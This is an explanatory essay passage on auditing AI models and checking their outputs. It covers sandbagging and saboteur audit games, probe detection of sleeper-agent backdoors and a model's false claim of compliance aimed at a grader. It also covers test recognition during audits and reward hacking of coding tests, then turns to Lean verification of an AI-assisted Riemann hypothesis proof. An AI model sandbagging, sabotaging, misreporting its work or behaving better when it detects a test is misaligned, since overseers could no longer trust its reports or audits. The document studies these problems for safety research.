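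The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three harmless ones as sandbagging, so they classified only one of the five correctly. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but also responded to the harmless models' odd habits. In a second phase, the auditors could train the models further, which helped them find the sandbagging model they had missed. They still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

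Auditors who didn't look inside the models did better on an easier problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations and summarised them. A researcher then read the summaries and some of the most suspicious conversations, and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but those flags got lost among thousands of other conversations. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide what they were doing, so this result is only weak evidence that auditors could catch models that do.

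### Detecting a fault without understanding it

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a very simple tool could detect one kind of planted fault almost perfectly. They studied *sleeper agents*, models trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes if it gave 2024. The detector takes three steps:

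1. Run the model on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", and again followed by "no", and store the activation at the last token each time.
2. Subtract the second activation from the first to get a direction.
3. For each new prompt, measure how far the activation at its last token extends along that direction. A high value predicts bad behaviour.

The two texts mention neither the year nor code, but detectors of this kind still scored above 99 per cent. The score is the probability that the detector gives a higher value to a random prompt that triggers the bad behaviour than to a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The same method found nothing in a model without the planted fault.

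The controls make it doubtful that the detector reads the model's own assessment of danger. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger scored up to 98.7 per cent, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent. That random direction isn't a practical detector, because choosing it required already knowing which prompts were dangerous. But its score shows how easy the two kinds of prompt were to separate. In some middle layers, the difference between them was the largest source of variation among the coding questions.

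The detector can warn someone that a prompt will trigger the fault, which may be enough for a person who only wants to block such prompts. It does not identify 2024 as the trigger or security holes as the result, or explain how the layers connect the two. Of the four abilities, it provides part of the first, predicting new cases. To get the second, a person could change parts of a flagged prompt and see when the detector's value drops, which might reveal that the year matters. The third would require tracing the mechanism.

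### Why natural faults may be different

MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that the large difference in activations may come from how the fault was planted, and don't know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training the model on one narrow subject, which changes a small, readable part of what the model represents. A fault that arises during ordinary training could be spread more widely.

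AuditBench shows how much the planting method matters. The same 14 behaviours were planted differently in four groups of models, and the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Nobody knows which group is most like a real model with a natural fault.

Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule, such as when to buy a car. That training had damaged the models' general abilities, and their scores for the quality of ordinary conversation had fallen to about 86 per cent of the original model's. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again by a gentler method. The logit lens became most useful for finding the rule in the models whose knowledge and conversation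 improved most. In a separate set of 19 models, the lens again tended to work better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. These are correlations, but they mean that we can't treat a success rate on planted faults as an upper limit for natural ones, where the rate could be higher or lower.

### Inspecting real models before release

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations mentioned that language well before the answer began, as if the user were not a native English speaker. They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the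 answer had not.

This was a natural fault, and inspection helped explain it, but people had already noticed the strange answers. Similarly, Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros in a program, then added a line saying it had used none. Anyone could have found the violation by comparing the program with the instruction. The descriptions added a possible reason for the line, since they mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. The model's written text did neither.

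The audits also found signs that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested, which its outputs mostly did not reveal. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, the descriptions showed these signs on 26 per cent of problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed them 16 per cent of the time, and the model never mentioned a test in its text. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good behaviour in an audit is weak evidence of how it will behave with users.

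Nobody can check these descriptions against a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic, which should make the model less likely to recognize them as tests. Signs of recognition in the descriptions became less common or stayed level on all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The method also misses cases. On a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, mentions of a test were more common in the model's written text than in the descriptions, partly because the researchers described only 50 tokens of each long response.

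### What it means when an audit finds nothing

Suppose an audit of a new model finds no fault. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a serious hidden fault, and let $d$ be the audit's detection rate, the share of such faults it finds. If the audit never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has a fault anyway:

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

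If $p$ is 20 per cent, an invented figure, then 200 of 1,000 such models have a fault. An audit with a detection rate of 15 per cent finds 30 of the faults and misses 170. It therefore finds nothing in 970 models, 170 of which are faulty, so a clean result lowers the estimated chance of a fault only from 20 per cent to 17.5 per cent.

| Detection rate | Probability of a fault after finding nothing |
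|---|---|
| 15% (best result above without training data) | 17.5% |
| 58% (best tool in AuditBench) | 9.5% |
| 95% (invented) | 1.2% |

Repeating the audit may not help much. If ten audits each had an independent 15 per cent chance of finding any fault, together they would miss only about 20 per cent of faults, and the probability that the model has a fault after all ten find nothing would fall to 4.7 per cent. But suppose the tool can detect only 30 per cent of faults, and finds each of those half the time. One audit still finds 15 per cent of faults, but ten audits miss 70 per cent, and the probability that the model has a fault remains about 15 per cent. Something similar happened in AuditBench with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behaviour, but with the generated chats it succeeded in 14 or 15 of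 16 runs on some of the models.

When an audit finds a fault, the finding may be a false alarm. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the auditors flagged half of the sandbagging models and all of the harmless ones, so a flag was no reason to think a model was sandbagging.

### Should researchers try to understand everything?

The share of natural faults that inspection detects is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model. Researchers disagree about how to make inspection reliable enough despite this.

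Amodei wants a "brain scan" for AI models, a check with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including deception and weaknesses in safety training. He argues that behaviour is unreliable evidence of deception, since a deceptive model would try to behave well, and that testers can find ways around a model's safety training only by trying them. His essay set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But he forecast only that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI some time between 2030 and 2035, and he worried that extremely powerful AI would arrive first.

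Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the real goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how well they rebuilt activations, but this turned out to be a poor indicator of how useful they were.

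*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the change with an example from Anthropic, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in existing tests. When researchers steered it by subtracting a test-recognition direction from its activations, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They did not need a full account of the model to discover that the tests had been misleading. In July 2025, Nanda had told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that incomplete methods could still be very useful when combined with other safety techniques.

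Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* defends the more ambitious aim. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Before the release, OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off but couldn't trace the feeling to a cause. Goodfire wants tools that can find such causes and repair them precisely. It argues this is feasible because researchers can measure and change anything inside a network, which biologists can't do with a living cell, and because the field is young, with perhaps fewer than 150 full-time researchers. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in optimism, but these arguments don't depend on that. Other critics of the change at Google DeepMind add that major scientific discoveries seldom begin with a known application.

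Both approaches have made progress since. In a 2026 study of an open Qwen model, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire found that most neurons had one main role. Natural language autoencoders did well on a measurable task, the audit game, and helped explain faults in real models. But the published audit results are far from Amodei's goal for 2027, which is only weeks away. Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six directions for the field, and warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

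The pragmatic side has the better case for today's audits, because a tool with a measured detection rate is more useful than an explanation that covers an unknown share of the model. The weakness of the pragmatic approach is that most tasks with known answers use planted faults, so researchers could become very good at finding those without getting better at finding natural ones. Full understanding would avoid this problem, but nobody has come close to achieving it in a large model.

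Developers could get some evidence of how well their audits find natural faults by recording the ones they miss. Suppose audits of several models find 12 serious faults, and users later discover 8 more that were present during the audits. The audits then found at most 60 per cent of the serious faults, since others may remain undiscovered.

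## Can an output be checked without understanding how it was produced?

If a model outputs "8,633 = 89 × 97", anyone can check it by multiplying the two numbers. Nobody needs to inspect the model to find out whether it calculated the answer, memorized it or guessed. Most outputs are harder to check, but software can now check mathematical proofs that are far too long for people to read.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. Where the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, this function is

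$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to $x$ differs from a simple estimate by little more than $\sqrt{x}$.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He did not publish a paper in ordinary mathematical language, which would have run to about 60,000 pages according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

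### What a proof checker verifies

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that someone, usually a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A proof that two even numbers have an even sum might look like this:

1. Since $a$ and $b$ are even, $a = 2m$ and $b = 2n$ (definition of "even").
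2. So $a + b = 2m + 2n$ (substitution).
3. And $2m + 2n = 2(m + n)$ (distributive law).
4. So $a + b$ is even (definition of "even").

At step 3, the checker confirms that the equation has the form of the distributive law. If the author had written $2mn$ instead, the checker would have rejected the proof. It applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the step, and the check requires no understanding of why the theorem is true.

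A dishonest or careless author could add the theorem itself as an axiom, and every later step would then be valid. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) therefore lists the axioms on which the results depend, and they are only Lean's three standard ones. Rubinstein also compiled all 175,187 files and ran them through Lean's *kernel*, the part of the software that applies the rules. A second, independently written kernel then checked the 1.48 million definitions and intermediate results that the proof uses. Neither kernel found an error.

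A kernel can itself have bugs. Kevin Buzzard, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog Xena, notes that Lean has had the kind of bug that can let a false proof through, and that an AI system might exploit another. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), therefore used several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as set theory is consistent. The communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release. Rubinstein's checks also covered a more general version of the hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude had proved at the same time.

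### What people still have to read

No checker can verify that the theorem in the file is the one people care about. Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive whole numbers and $n$ is at least 3. His two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because the whole numbers in Lean include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

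People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a file defined the zeta function only where the infinite sum above converges. The function has no zeros there, so "every zero has real part ½" would be trivially true, and every kernel would accept a short proof of it.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis already existed. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how it became part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts examined it. Two programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines is exactly this statement. People therefore only had to check one short statement and the definitions it uses, while software could check the proof.

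Other theorems take more reading to check. Axiom Math, which builds AI systems for mathematics, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions that the statement depends on, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked all of the most intricate ones.

A formal proof may also differ from the paper that comes with it. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen studied OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that the Lean proof and the written proof do not correspond (summarised in Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann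 Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A mathematician who learned the written argument could then have a correct result and a plausible account that isn't the reason it passed the check, like someone who reads an unfaithful chain of thought.

### That it is true, why it is true, and how the model found it

Someone can know that a theorem is true, understand why it is true, or understand how its author found the proof, and can have one of these without the others.

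| | Do people know it is true? | Do they understand why? | Do they understand how the proof came about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes out Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The four-colour theorem | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Yes | In outline | In outline |

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check. Anyone could read the program and see how it reached its result, but a long list of successful checks gives no short reason why four colours are enough.

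The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result meant changing what "proof" means. Earlier proofs had been *surveyable*, meaning a mathematician could go through every step. Nobody had gone through the computer's part of this one, so mathematicians believed it much as scientists believe an experiment. Tymoczko imagined a community on Mars whose best mathematician, Simon, produces arguments too long for anyone else to follow. The others come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, though people have better reasons to trust a computer.

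Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is one, but that surveyability isn't part of what makes it a proof. On his view, computers gave mathematicians a new way of checking proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out the same year that mathematicians had long relied on calculations they had not gone through themselves, assuming that whoever did them had made no mistakes.

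Teller's reply fits the Lean case well. A valid sequence of steps from the axioms exists whether or not anyone reads it, and a small kernel that many people have examined is a better authority than Simon. But Tymoczko was right that trust in the result is partly empirical, because it depends on programs and machines having worked properly. The independent checks make a failure extremely unlikely, but the evidence is still partly empirical.

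The length of a proof also doesn't determine whether people can understand it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines, which passed Rubinstein's checks too. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 working years to read the original and five weeks to read the short version. Reading time is a crude measure, but by it the short proof is surveyable. A reader could still confirm every line without seeing the idea that makes the argument work.

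In a 1994 essay, the geometer William Thurston put understanding first. He thought the dispute over the four-colour theorem reflected a wish to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. He also described a mistake he made as a young man, when he proved many results about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) without conveying the way of thinking that other mathematicians needed to join in. They soon left the subject. Tao (2026) had a similar worry in September, warning that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances.

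### What mathematicians have learned from the Riemann proof

The proof's outline is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into three steps. The first concerns a weighted sum over primes, with its expected value subtracted. Number theory supplies an upper bound on combinations of such sums over arbitrarily distant ranges of $x$:

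$$G(x) \le x^{1/2 + 9\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. In the second step, a zero with real part 0.6, say, would make such a sum swing up and down by roughly $x^{0.6}$. When $x$ is $10^{100}$, that is $10^{60}$, while $x^{0.5}$ is only $10^{50}$. The upward swings would eventually break the bound, so no zero can have a real part above ½. The third step uses a symmetry of the zeta function. A zero to the left of ½ would have a mirror image to the right, so there are none on the left either.

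This explains why the bound implies the hypothesis, but not why the bound holds, which is the hard part. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in more classical terms, but doesn't prove any of them outright. The Lean files contain a full proof, so the gaps in the guide's explanation don't weaken the evidence that the theorem is true.

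In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranked this result as the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results. He expected digestion to take some time, but thought it would help that mathematicians could talk to a human author. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. Mathematicians are interested in the proof. Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that hundreds of them crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December for a talk on it.

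Some people think the result has little value until this work is done. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can share and use. They argue that a real solution needs both. After the Riemann proof appeared, they applied this argument to it in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, and must at least say which steps are new and which were already well known.

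"Empty" is too strong, though they are right that the Lean files alone explain almost nothing. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and can now drop the assumption. Nine days after the release, Axiom Math used the method in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) to prove the corresponding result for relatives of the zeta function that come from larger number systems. This shows that the method is fruitful, but it doesn't show that many people understand it.

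A readable argument can be understood, but it is harder to check. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the draft was 940 pages long, one expert had been reading it for months, and readers using AI models reported problems within hours. Mathematicians can also have both a readable proof and a formal one. When Claude found an earlier and smaller result about the zeta function, two of Anthropic's mathematicians worked out what it meant while a colleague and Claude formalized it in Lean.

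We know part of how Claude found the proof. Alpöge started from two ideas in a simpler setting and steered towards a similar situation for the primes. Claude then proposed steps he had not foreseen, such as chaining together about $\sqrt{x}$ copies of a construction called a theta lift. To understand the discovery in the sense that applies to models, somebody would also have to explain what in Claude's activations led to that suggestion, but an attribution graph covers only one token at a time. Nobody needs this explanation to trust the theorem, but it could help people predict which other problems Claude can solve.

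### Diagnoses, policies and code

A good checker makes the source of an output nearly irrelevant. Suppose a share $a$ of a model's outputs are right, and a check accepts a share $r$ of the right ones and $f$ of the wrong ones. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{a\,r}{a\,r + (1-a)f}$$

If 1 per cent of a model's proofs are right, and the checker accepts all of those and one in a million of the wrong ones (an invented figure), then 99.99 per cent of accepted proofs are right. The people who judged DeepSeek R1's exam answers by reading its full reasoning were a much weaker check. When a model is right half the time, their approval raises the chance that an answer is right from 50 to only 58 per cent. If a check accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, the formula gives $a$, which is how often the model is right without the check.

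Many important outputs are close to that last case. A doctor can sometimes confirm a model's diagnosis with a further test, but often there is none, or the answer comes years later. Treatment can also hide a mistake, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. A policy recommendation is even harder to check. If a model advises a city to abolish parking charges, nobody can observe the same city in the same year with the charges in place, and residents may disagree about what would count as success, which leaves no agreed statement to verify.

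Code is in between, because people can state and prove some of the properties they want. An interview in The Peterman Post describes a proof that compressing data with a program and then decompressing it returns the original data. That is a strong guarantee, but a program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy it, without compressing anything. To prove a 20,000-line change correct, someone would have to write down everything the software should and should not do, including requirements nobody had thought to mention.

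Developers usually rely on tests instead, and the reliability of those tests depends partly on how the model works. A model rewarded in training for passing tests may learn to write code that passes them but fails elsewhere. This raises $f$ even though the tests haven't changed. A reviewer who reads the model's reasoning can sometimes find that it looked up the expected test results, which a passed test could not reveal.

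Information about the process matters more for these outputs because it can change the estimate of $a$ for a particular case. A doctor who knows that a model treats asthma as lowering risk has reason to distrust its advice on patients with asthma, however accurate it is on average. Proofs about a model's accuracy would be better still, but so far they exist only for very small networks and precisely defined tasks. A reviewer can still separate out the parts of a recommendation that anyone can check, such as its figures and references, and spend the time saved on the parts that require judgement.

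### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Inspecting a model may also teach people something about the field it works in. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for ideas that people did not already have and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

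When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares the line of play it prefers with worse alternatives. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction $v$ in the activations that separates the two at every step $t$:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation along the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation along a worse one. They then kept only the directions that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games. They used positions that strongly expressed one of these directions as puzzles.

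The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied positions along with the moves AlphaZero chose in them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same directions. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the study measured the first of the four abilities, predicting what the model does in new cases.

| Grandmaster | Right before studying | Right afterwards |
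|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but these percentages are based on only 12 puzzles per round for the first three and 16 for the fourth, who solved only one more than before. Together, they went from 13 right out of 52 to 24. Luck alone would seldom produce such a rise if the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, but that is difficult to guarantee with so few puzzles.

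The study also had no comparison group. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, which are outputs, without any description of the ideas in words. The researchers used the network's activations only to choose the examples. Chess players had already learned from AlphaZero's published games, and the grandmasters may have improved just by getting used to its style. To find out whether looking inside the network helped, researchers would have to give other grandmasters the same amount of practice on AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen without its activations.
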